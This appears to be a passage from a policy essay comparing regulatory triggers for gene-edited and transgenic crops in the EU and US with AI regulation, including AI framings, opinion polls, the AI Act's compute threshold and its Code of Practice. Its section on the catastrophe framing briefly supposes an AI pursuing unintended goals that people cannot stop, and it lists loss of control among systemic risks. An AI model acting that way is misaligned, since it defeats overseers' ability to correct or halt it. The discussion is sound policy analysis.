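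For engineered plants that do contain pest DNA, developers again have to petition USDA and show that each one is not a plant pest. In August 2026 the department deregulated an American chestnut tree engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson, 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*). Schmid had cited the destruction of this species by an imported fungus when warning the European Parliament about releasing new organisms. In November USDA asked for comments on a petition for an engineered maize (Bergeson, 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

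USDA may soon abandon the old rule again. In its *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), published on 15 May, USDA wrote that decades of experience had revealed no materially different risks in engineered plants, and asked whether it should keep distinguishing them from conventional ones. One option is to regulate them under part 330 of its rules, which governs the movement of plant pests in general. Engineered maize, like conventional maize, would then need a permit only if it was itself a pest. That would bring USDA's rules into line with the principle the White House announced in 1986.

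### Three wheat plants under four sets of rules

Suppose three breeders want wheat with shorter stems, which is less likely to fall over in the wind. The first uses radiation and finds a plant that has lost ten nucleotides from a gene for height. The second deletes the same ten with CRISPR, leaving no foreign DNA in the plant. The third uses *Agrobacterium* to insert a gene from thale cress, a small weed that cannot cross with wheat. All three plants grow equally short.

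| Rules | Radiation | Gene editing | Transgenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDA before 2020, and again since December 2024 | No review | No review if no plant-pest DNA is involved | Permit or notification for trials, then a petition |
| USDA under SECURE | No review | Exempt, with optional confirmation | Status review, unless USDA had already cleared the same trait and mechanism in wheat |
| EU after the 2018 judgment | Exempt from GMO law | Full GMO authorisation and labels | Full GMO authorisation and labels |
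| EU under the 2026 regulation | Exempt from GMO law | Category 1 check and a seed label | Full GMO authorisation and labels |

The second breeder's edited wheat is by far the best test because it is genetically identical to the first breeder's irradiated wheat where the DNA was changed. From 2018 the EU required a full risk assessment for the edited wheat but nothing under GMO law for the irradiated wheat. A short check will replace the assessment from 2028, but organic farmers will still be allowed to sow only the irradiated wheat of the two.

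The gap widens if the missing nucleotides make the wheat tolerate a herbicide instead of shortening its stems. The irradiated plant is still exempt, while the edited plant falls into category 2 and needs a full authorisation. The two plants have the same trait and would cause the same problems with weeds, so in this case the trigger depends on technique as much as it did in 1990.

USDA barely changed its treatment of the edited wheat, although it replaced its old rule with SECURE in 2020 and the old rule later came back into force. The breeder could sell the wheat under either rule. The old rule did not cover the wheat because the plant contained no pest DNA, while SECURE exempted it because a conventional breeder could have made it. A government can therefore change the form of a rule without changing what happens to a particular crop.

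Detection will remain a problem in Europe. Someone could import the edited wheat without a category 1 declaration and claim that radiation caused the deletion, and a laboratory could not disprove this from the deletion alone. The new law reduces the incentive to lie, since honest breeders face a check that takes a few months at most. But enforcement still depends on records of how breeders made the plant.

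### Should anyone check or label an edited plant?

Supporters of the reforms think identical plants should be regulated the same way. The Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for lighter rules, makes this case for the EU law and for USDA's proposed break with its old rule in *Global Shifts in Plant Biotech Regulations* (2026). It reports that more than a third of companies working on the new techniques scaled back or halted that research after the 2018 judgment. It puts the average cost of bringing a new biotech trait to market at $115 million for the four largest companies, with more than a third of that spent on regulation. Small firms and universities cannot afford this, so they have little reason to work on minor crops. The cost figure mostly reflects large companies seeking approval in many countries, however, so a single small edit should cost far less.

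The institute would also go further than the EU by treating transgenic crops like conventional ones, with a list of warning signs that would trigger a review regardless of the technique used. Seed companies are happier with the compromise, and Davies (2026), in *EU passes gene editing regulation*, reports that they praised it as a breakthrough.

Critics reply that the size of an edit is a poor predictor of its effects. Deleting ten nucleotides can change a plant more than a long insertion elsewhere, and breeders use CRISPR to make changes that have an effect. The European criteria limit the number and size of changes regardless of what each one does, except for the two excluded traits. Other laws provide some protection. A separate EU law classifies an edited food as a "novel food" and requires a risk assessment if the food has significantly changed nutritional value or more undesirable substances.

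The critics' argument is sound, but it applies equally to mutations caused by radiation, which the EU's GMO law exempts. They could answer that regulators should review those plants too. The 2002 Academy study supports that answer, and it also considered genetic engineering a justifiable trigger for at least an initial review. But if critics defend only the existing EU distinction, they have to explain why the same ten missing nucleotides are dangerous when gene editing removes them and harmless when radiation does. I see no safety argument that explains this for the short wheat.

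The case for labels is stronger because it does not depend on risk. Many critics care about who owns the seed. In Organic & Non-GMO Insights' *Victory! Federal Court Strikes Down Lax GMO Rules* (2024), Jim Goodman, president of the National Family Farm Coalition's board, said farmers would have no fairness in the seed market if agrochemical companies could approve their own patented products. Organic farmers also pay to keep engineered pollen and seed out of their crops, which gave the plaintiffs in the American case the right to sue.

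Even some businesses wanted more openness than SECURE offered. The Congressional Research Service quotes a grain and feed trade association that feared the rule's lack of transparency would disrupt trade, presumably because foreign buyers might reject shipments containing plants they had never heard of. The EU's public database and seed labels would largely meet this concern. They help shoppers much less, because the compulsory label applies only to seed. A miller who wants unedited wheat will have to get assurances from farmers.

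Patents also bring back the contradiction that Jasanoff noticed in the 1980s. A company can patent a category 1 plant as an invention while the law treats the plant as equivalent to something nature could have produced. The legislators did not let patents affect a plant's status, but they required breeders to disclose them and told the Commission to study whether patents raise seed prices or concentrate the market.

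### What held the old triggers in place

When the new regulation starts to apply in 2028, the European trigger of 1990 will be 38 years old. USDA's trigger lasted from 1987 to 2020 and took effect again four years later.

In Europe, most of the delay is explained by the existing statute and the number of institutions that could block a change to it. The Commission could not amend the list of techniques alone, and the judges declined to read the exemption broadly. The new law came eight years after their ruling and five years after the Commission's critical study. The Commission had changed its view of edited plants by 2021 at the latest, so the old form of regulation outlasted at least one institution's framing.

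Statutes explain less of the American case. The plant-pest law accounts for the trigger USDA adopted in 1987, but in 2000 Congress gave the department wider powers over weeds, and it twice proposed to use them. The old trigger stayed in place first because of the department's indecision and then because of a lawsuit. The White House had told agencies since 1986 to regulate products, so for most of this period USDA's rule contradicted the official framing. The rule's survival is better evidence of lock-in than the general continuity of American policy, and the contradiction counts against the idea that a framing produces a matching form.

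Detection problems helped loosen the European rule, but they probably weren't enough on their own. The EU already relies on paperwork to enforce labels on refined oil from GM soya. Edited wheat is harder because even the seed may be impossible to identify as edited, whereas inspectors can test GM soya beans before pressing. Still, a government determined to keep the old rule could have demanded more records.

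Competitiveness was one reason legislators acted. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council wrote of innovation, food security and the EU's "strategic autonomy", and hoped that edited crops would help farmers cope with climate change and use fewer resources. They kept the precautionary principle in the first article. Europe did not fully adopt the American framing, because legislators came to see small edits as a kind of ordinary breeding but still saw transgenic crops as a separate risk.

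The idea behind the new European test also dates back to 1990, when the Council exempted some fused plant cells if traditional breeding could produce the same plant. The 2026 regulation applies much the same idea to gene editing. The technique used still triggers the law, which keeps full authorisation for transgenic crops and the exemption for radiation.

SECURE relied on the same comparison with conventional breeding, and a single judge could cancel it because it was an agency rule with a poorly explained premise. The European version is legislation, so a future Parliament or Council that wants to change it will face the same obstacles that delayed it. But the Commission can adjust the numerical criteria alone if it publishes scientific evidence that they no longer reflect what happens in nature or conventional breeding. In the United States, the Breakthrough Institute wants Congress to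 write the institute's preferred reforms into law so that the next administration cannot easily reverse them.

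## How AI is pictured: catastrophe, productive force and present harm

Legislators chose the triggers for most of the crop rules decades ago. AI allows a different test, because governments are still choosing the triggers for regulating it while people argue openly about how to describe the technology. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguishes three framings in that argument, which present AI as a possible catastrophe, as a force of production and national strength, or as a source of harm that workers and citizens already suffer.

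### The framings and their remedies

The best-known statement of the catastrophe framing is a single sentence from May 2023, in which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of scientists. Britain's deputy prime minister used almost the same words at the United Nations that September, according to Druzin, Boute and Ramsden's *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The worry is that developers will build a system more capable than people, find that it pursues goals they never intended, and be unable to stop it.

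These warnings intensified in the autumn of 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported his resignation and a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay urging safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

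People who share this framing propose very different remedies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has studied the problem for two decades, wants an international "off switch" that would let governments halt development. Druzin and colleagues, who are legal scholars, rely on the precautionary principle, which the EU wrote into its GMO law in 2001. They accept that scientists disagree about how likely extinction is, but argue that the possible harm is large enough to oblige states to act under international law, particularly the right to life. Lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content. Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate without settling what should trigger the rules. Some people inside the companies conclude instead that careful developers should stay in the lead.

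*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, is an extreme version of the productive-force framing. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth", that markets find better solutions than central planners, and that regulators and sceptics mostly get in the way. He sees stagnation as the danger and thinks the people who build technology should be left alone to prevent it.

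Governments that describe AI as a productive force usually intervene to promote it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed removing rules that slow developers down, but also faster construction of data centres and federal help for exports of American AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) quotes the president as saying that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 promised public money for large computing centres where European companies and researchers could train models, eight months after the AI Act had entered into force. The EU was therefore promoting AI as an industry while regulating it as a hazard, much as it had done with biotechnology in the 1980s.

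Critical AI scholars, who hold the present-harm framing, think talk of extinction or abundance distracts from the harms AI is already causing, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants communities affected by a technology to help choose the research questions and be paid for taking part. It also defends their right to refuse a harmful system, even one that would work.

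One person can hold more than one of these views. In 2024, a year after he signed the extinction statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a 2026 study of essays by AI company leaders, treats this promise as a claim to authority, since it presents whoever builds the technology as acting for humanity rather than a company. A company leader can also use a warning of catastrophe to claim authority, by arguing that his own firm is the safest one to build the technology.

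If the way lawmakers frame AI determines which trigger they write into law, those who fear catastrophe would single out the most capable models, whatever people use them for, and check them before release. The trigger could be the computing power used in training or the size of the developer. Lawmakers worried about present harm would regulate particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Those who see mainly a productive force would write no special trigger and rely on existing law, as the White House did for crops in 1986. These predictions are loose, because a law can have several triggers and lawmakers can have several worries, but a law could still contradict them.

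### What researchers have found in the texts

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text for each framing: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's statement of its research philosophy. They asked what future each text described, whose interests and values counted in it, what role science and technology played, and how much people could still change. They found that all three texts present the future as largely fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy. MIRI expects extinction unless governments intervene, Andreessen expects prosperity if governments stay out, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless communities resist.

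A single text is weak evidence about a whole movement, and manifesto writers tend to exaggerate. The three texts also have different purposes. MIRI's makes a case for government action, whereas DAIR's explains how one institute does research, so DAIR's is a poor guide to the laws that critical scholars want. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critical scholars favour regulation and have informed the EU AI Act, but that some of them regard reform as futile.

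The link from manifestos to law is harder still to trace. Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same assumptions about a fixed future in several governments' policies, but they say it is unclear whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel. They leave that question to future researchers, who could interview the people involved. This missing step matters most for finding out whether the way AI is framed determines what triggers regulation.

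Scholars can also disagree about which framing a legal text expresses. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that President Biden's 2023 order on AI equated computing power with danger, citing its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Druzin and colleagues describe the same order as limited to issues such as fraud, disinformation, cybersecurity and jobs. Both descriptions have some basis in the order, so a researcher who looks for a match between framing and law will often find one, especially in a long document that many officials helped to write.

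The most cited comparison of governments is an older paper, *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021). It covers 14 documents that governments published between 2017 and 2021, five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. The documents include strategies, a summit report and a speech by President Macron. Bareis and Katzenbach read them closely, grouped the recurring themes and worked out how these fitted together into an argument.

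All four governments said that AI was inevitable, that rivals were racing ahead, and that the future was uncertain enough to need strong leadership. But they wanted different things from AI. Germany emphasised manufacturing and ethical principles, and France emphasised human flourishing, with examples from medicine and clean transport. The United States linked AI to free markets and the American worker, and China linked it to social order.

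Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that such strategies have a "performative lock-in function". Once politicians have promised an AI future and spent money on it, they come under pressure to deliver, and other paths become harder to take. This is plausible, but their evidence consists of the promises themselves, and they did not follow the spending or the laws that came afterwards. They are also more cautious in their discussion than the phrase suggests, saying only that path dependency "might even lead to lock-in effects" and that lawsuits or a change of government could interrupt it.

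Bareis and Katzenbach also describe a different kind of lock-in from the one in the crop cases, where a trigger outlasted the reasons for adopting it. Theirs is a commitment to developing a technology, so a government could be locked into subsidising AI and still rewrite its AI rules every year.

Bareis and Katzenbach's comparison offers some evidence about law, although they did not design it for that purpose. France and Germany had different visions of AI but ended up under the same AI Act. The 1990 GMO directive also imposed a single regulatory trigger on countries that disagreed about the technology. In both cases, national views and the EU's power to make common rules both mattered.

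Later work has tried to make these comparisons more rigorous. Vanessa Richter's thesis on Germany, the United States and China, *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026), includes a chapter written with Katzenbach and Mike Schäfer that separates imaginaries from framings. A framing is mainly communication, whereas an imaginary also involves money, institutions and other efforts to bring about a future. The three researchers admit that scholars still measure imaginaries vaguely and inconsistently. By their definition, researchers can identify a framing from texts alone, but they need evidence of spending or institution-building to identify an imaginary.

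Responses to a draft law are more useful than manifestos because they address actual legal provisions. Bakiner (2023), as summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev, analysed 302 responses to the draft EU AI Act and found that interest groups described the dangers of AI differently and disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should affect the rules. This is good evidence that several framings were competing while the law could still change, but it does not explain why some had more influence than others.

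*Who Can Change Course?*, a 2026 review of research on AI sovereignty, concludes that policy texts are more reliable evidence of intentions than of implementation or social outcomes. For testing the claim about framing, the most useful part of a text is often its date, which can show whether the framing came before the legal form. But the text cannot show that the same officials would have written a different law if they had described AI differently. To show that, researchers need internal minutes, rejected drafts and interviews, like those Kritikos used to reconstruct the quarrel within the Commission over GMOs.

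### Strict rules for a productive force in China

Picturing AI as a productive force has not led to light regulation in China. The country's national AI plan of 2017, which Bareis and Katzenbach quote, calls AI "a new powerful engine, reconstructing production, distribution, exchange, consumption". Yet under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules do not apply to research or to systems that the public cannot use. Public release therefore triggers the rules, and the company has to satisfy officials first, as a seed company does in Europe.

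A defender of the framing claim could reply that Chinese officials also see AI as a matter of social stability. In the 2017 plan, they hoped AI would help the state notice changes in what groups of people think and feel. A government that wants to monitor opinion so closely will also worry about a chatbot that might change it. This is fair, but it means that officials held two framings at once and that the one in their industrial policy did not decide the form of the rules. Another explanation is that China already had a powerful internet regulator, and companies were registering their recommendation algorithms with it before ChatGPT appeared. Officials could extend that system to chatbots however they described the technology.

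### Are Americans less worried than Europeans?

The EU has a general law on AI, whereas American federal policy now treats AI largely as a productive force. Surveys have found that Americans are more worried about AI than Europeans are, so this difference in policy does not appear to reflect public feeling.

In 2025 Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report in *How People Around the World View AI* that 5,023 Americans answered in June and that the 28,333 interviews in the other countries took place between January and April. Pew also asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and put this question to a separate sample of 3,605 Americans in March. Pew Research Center's *Topline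 questionnaire* (2025) gives these results for the United States and the nine EU countries in the survey.

| Country | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Trust own country to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 44% |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 37% |
| Greece | 47% | 10% | 22% |
| Spain | 39% | 19% | 55% |
| Poland | 37% | 15% | 53% |
| France | 35% | 15% | 47% |
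| Netherlands | 34% | 16% | 68% |
| Hungary | 33% | 18% | 56% |
| Sweden | 31% | 22% | 55% |
| Germany | 29% | 17% | 70% |

Americans were as worried as Italians and far more worried than Germans. Germany was the most cautious country in Jasanoff's account of biotechnology, but in 2025 it had the smallest share of worried people among these ten. The EU countries differed by as much as 21 percentage points, although the same AI Act covers them all.

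Trust may explain some of this pattern. The three countries with the largest shares of worried people also have the smallest shares who trust their own country to regulate AI. People may worry because they expect poor regulation, or they may distrust regulators because they already worry about AI; the survey cannot show which. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU to regulate AI and 44% trusted their own country.

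Newer surveys also find Americans unusually pessimistic. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* reports a Mandate poll of nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. Half of Americans said AI was already having negative effects on society, compared with 35% of continental Europeans. In a Public First poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, described in GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, the United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to think AI would make their country's economy worse.

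In the Mandate survey, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they did not know, so the results do not show that continental Europeans are enthusiastic about AI. Social Europe suggests that Americans are more hostile because they already feel some of its harms, such as data centres in their neighbourhoods and job losses that people blame on AI. In the survey, 63% of Americans said that a data centre next door would be bad news, a much higher share than in the European countries. If this explanation is right, opinion in Europe could turn against AI as the same harms arrive there, just as support for GM food fell once the food reached the shops.

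A general question about concern also reveals little about which framing of AI a person holds, since the concern may be about extinction, a lost job or a faked photograph. *Conditional Values*, an October 2026 study of attitudes to AI, warns that a single broad evaluation cannot recover a complete sociotechnical imaginary. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. Many of Public First's interviewees described AI taking control. The public does not seem to divide neatly into three camps, and a worried person could support a law based on any of several triggers.

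People on both continents lean towards regulation. In the EU's 2026 Special Eurobarometer, 80% of respondents wanted AI development carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if this constrained developers, and 15% wanted as few restrictions as possible, according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). In the United States, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 41% of respondents thought federal regulation would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. The surveys asked different questions, so their percentages cannot be compared directly, but the US figures do not suggest that Americans want their government to leave AI unregulated.

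American opinion has also been steady while federal policy has changed. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It then stayed between 50% and 52% until the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026. During those years presidential orders shifted their emphasis from safety to competition, which evidently did not require a change in public opinion.

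Americans objected to GM crops less than Germans or the French did, which matched the looser US rules. For AI, more people are worried in the United States, even though it has the weaker general law. Greater public fear in Europe therefore cannot explain why the EU passed the AI Act and Congress has passed nothing like it.

Jasanoff's explanation does not depend on public opinion, so this result does not undermine it. But the polls make it hard to call the productive-force view an American imaginary. Jasanoff's American imaginary includes citizens who are eager for what innovation brings, and in June 2026 only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. There is better evidence for a shared vision of national leadership. Pew Research Center found that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI, and another 34% considered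 it somewhat important. However, the share who considered it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans but only 34% among Democrats and 26% among adults under 30.

For now, it is safer to describe the productive-force view as one held by the federal government and much of the industry. American voters who want stricter rules must get them past a president and a Congress with other priorities, or turn to their state legislatures. If public worry influences AI law in the United States, its effects should therefore appear in the states first.

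## The EU AI Act: a product-safety law extended to general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the AI that worried regulators at the time performed a single task, such as ranking job applicants or recognising faces. The Commission therefore based most of the duties in its draft on what people use a system for, whereas it had based its crop rules on the technique used to produce the crop.

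The draft defined AI as software made with any of the techniques listed in an annex, which covered machine learning, logical rules and statistics. The GMO directive also used a list of techniques, but a plant made with a listed technique needed official consent, whereas most software made with a listed technique would have faced no further duties. Lawmakers later dropped the annex and defined AI by what a system does, mainly its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce predictions, content or decisions.

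### Rules borrowed from toys and lifts

Since the 1980s the EU has regulated many manufactured goods, including toys and lifts, in roughly the same way. Legislators set general safety requirements, and standards bodies work out the technical details. The manufacturer then checks and documents that the product meets the requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For riskier goods an independent organisation has to do the checking. The manufacturer then puts the CE mark on the product and may sell it anywhere in the EU.

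The Commission applied this system to AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a guide to the law, describes four levels of risk.

| Level of risk | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; emotion recognition in workplaces | Ban |
| High | Software that sorts CVs; AI in robot-assisted surgery | Conformity assessment and CE mark |
| Limited | A customer-service chatbot | Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
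| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

An AI system can count as high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, or because its purpose appears on a list that includes hiring, education and credit. Its provider, usually the developer, has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and make sure people can oversee the system. For most of the listed purposes, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. A developer can therefore sell software that sorts CVs without an official's approval, whereas a seed company needs written consent before it plants GM maize.

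According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026), South Korea and Vietnam also have laws that treat AI as a product, and Canada and Brazil have considered them. This makes it harder to explain why the EU regulates AI as a product by pointing to a specifically European view of technology, though some of these countries may have copied the EU.

### What lawmakers added after ChatGPT

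A law based on intended use does not work well for a model with no particular use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a model differs from one built for a specific task. The developer of a CV sorter trains it on examples of the task it will perform. The developer of a language model trains it to predict missing words in huge amounts of text, and other companies later adapt it to jobs the developer may never have thought of.

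While negotiating the AI Act, Parliament and the member governments added separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many systems. They reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties for these models began a year later.

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The list draws on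 both the catastrophe framing and the present-harm framing.

The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train it, so the trigger depends on how the model was made. The developer must notify the European Commission but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it says that the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. It can change the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects.

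The timing fits the claim that framing determines what triggers regulation. AI company leaders signed the statement on extinction in May 2023, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted it to Parliament that September. Negotiators agreed on the compute threshold three months later.

But lawmakers could have reached the same threshold for other reasons. They needed something they could measure before anyone knew how people would use a model, and an American presidential order had just used a compute threshold. Industrial interests also mattered. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy called for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on general-purpose models. France and Germany both had startups developing these models, and a high threshold spared smaller developers the heaviest duties. The sequence of events cannot show which of these reasons mattered most.

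### Two models on either side of the line

A language model's training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Presumption of systemic risk |
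|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | No |
| 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The two models in the table would probably have similar abilities, but only the provider of the larger one would have the extra duties. The EU's 2026 law on gene editing sets a similarly sharp cutoff of 20 nucleotides per insertion.

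The smaller model might not stay below the threshold for long. The legislators wanted the total to include later training that improves a model and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Another 10²⁴ operations, about 11% of the original amount, would bring the smaller model to the threshold. Officials cannot determine the total by examining the finished model, so they depend on the developer's records, much as inspectors of edited wheat depend on the breeder's.

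One company might build the larger model into an app that suggests recipes, and another might build it into software that ranks job applicants.

| | Recipe app | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of the model's developer | Documentation, copyright policy, and testing and reduction of systemic risks | The same |
| Duties of the company that builds the application | Users must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI | High-risk requirements, conformity assessment and CE mark |

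If both companies switched to the smaller model, its developer would have no systemic-risk duties. The hiring company's duties would stay the same, even if it used a tiny model that could only rank CVs. The trigger for the hiring software is therefore as product-based as any in American crop law, while the model's heaviest duties depend mainly on how the developer made it.

### Does the threshold repeat the mistake of GMO law?

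Wang and colleagues think lawmakers should usually regulate uses and consequences, because rules aimed at general-purpose models end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model can suggest recipes and screen job applicants, and these uses have little else in common, so a rule for the model can refer only to technical facts such as its size. Those facts are little help in judging whether an applicant will be treated fairly. A technical rule also covers some harmless systems and misses some dangerous ones, and companies can redesign their systems to avoid it.

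They use European GMO law as a warning. In their account, the law targeted recombinant DNA, so seed companies turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which can produce the same commercial traits as recombinant DNA with comparable or greater risks. They call this an example of what the legal scholar Dan Burk named "perverse innovations", which comply with a rule's wording but defeat its purpose.

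The history is more complicated, since breeders were using radiation long before the Council deliberately exempted it. But herbicide-tolerant mutants were not subject to the review that engineered plants needed, so the warning about uneven treatment is fair.

An AI developer can get around a compute threshold in similar ways. It can find a more efficient training method, or let a finished model spend longer on each answer, which improves results without adding to the training compute. Wang and colleagues mention small misinformation bots as harmful systems that a threshold would miss. The EU's threshold covers only general-purpose models, so it would not apply to the large climate model they give as an example of a harmless system that a threshold would catch.

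Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is only a first filter, used to select the few models whose capabilities should then be tested. Developers can estimate their compute use before training, whereas many dangerous abilities become apparent only afterwards. The EU's rules mostly fit this defence, since a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can add a model below the threshold. GMO law also used technique as a filter before assessors studied the plant itself, but a company could not exempt its engineered maize from the rules by showing that it was harmless.

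The two sides are closer than the comparison with GMO law suggests. Wang and colleagues accept technical triggers as a last resort if rules about use are impractical, the benefits outweigh the costs, and the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself. They compare AI with nuclear power, where governments control the materials without waiting for an accident, and say that catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI call for technology-specific rules. So their argument counts mainly against using compute as a trigger for rules on discrimination or bad legal advice, harms for which the EU relies largely on rules about use.

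The threshold is most likely to fail as a filter by becoming outdated. If developers learn to produce the same abilities with a tenth of the compute, dangerous models will fall below 10²⁵ floating-point operations, while ordinary models may rise above that number as computing gets cheaper. The Commission can adjust the number much more easily than it could have changed the GMO directive's list of techniques, but it has to notice the problem and be willing to act.

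### The Code of Practice

The duties on systemic risk are very general. Lawmakers did not define an acceptable risk or say which tests a developer should run. In July 2025 the Commission published a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to fill in the details until technical standards are ready. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners.

The code of practice for general-purpose models has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Every provider of a general-purpose model can use the first two, and the third is for providers of models with systemic risk. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) sets out the third chapter's main commitments. A company writes a safety framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept. It then evaluates each model, estimates the risks,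 adds safeguards, and releases the model only if the remaining risk is within that limit. It reports the results to the Commission's AI Office, continues to monitor the model after release, and makes particular executives responsible.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers apply to every provider. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show compliance another way. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed.

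The company therefore proposes its own risk limit and produces most of the evidence that it has stayed within that limit. Seed companies also supply the data in their applications, but public authorities decide whether the risk is acceptable. For AI, the company makes that judgement, and officials may challenge it afterwards.

Oleart and Flores Moleón compared the Code with the AI Act and with *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which a Commission-appointed expert group wrote in 2019. They examined eight features of each document, including the future it described, the actors it made responsible, and whether it treated AI as a problem or a solution. They found the same sociotechnical imaginary in all three, in which AI is coming, it will benefit nearly every part of society, and experts can manage the risks. They call this view technosolutionist because it turns questions about who holds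 power into technical problems.

They also found a change of emphasis, which they call a gradual evolution rather than a break. The 2019 group wanted citizens and campaigners to take part and warned that no code could replace ethical reasoning. Under the 2025 Code, companies earn trust mainly by documenting their tests. Oleart and Flores Moleón also call the phrase "human-centric AI" "political bullshit" and object that it doesn't specify whether the humans are the owners of AI companies or the low-paid workers who label their data.

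Some of this criticism goes too far. The critics say that the AI Act never acknowledges the environmental impact of developing AI, but an annex requires providers of general-purpose models to record energy consumption. They find it revealing that the large companies are not named, although laws usually refer to categories of company. Ethical guidelines will also sound more reflective than a compliance manual, whoever writes them. The critics' point about the Code is stronger, because the companies do write their own safety frameworks.

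If a single imaginary, a broad vision of beneficial, manageable AI, lasted from 2019 to 2025, it cannot by itself explain the choice of trigger for the Act's duties. The Commission proposed duties based on use in 2021, and lawmakers added a compute threshold two and a half years later. A narrower change in framing, from unfair decisions to dangerous models, could still explain the addition, as could the arrival of a kind of AI that the original draft did not fit.

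### Later deadlines for high-risk AI

The conformity assessments for high-risk AI depended on technical standards that were not ready. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (19 November 2025) proposed postponing the high-risk duties until standards and other support were available, with a final deadline in case these took too long. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates.

According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards and slow preparations by national authorities led to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". The legislators signed the regulation on 8 July 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Without the regulation, most duties for high-risk systems would have begun six days later.

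| Rule | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

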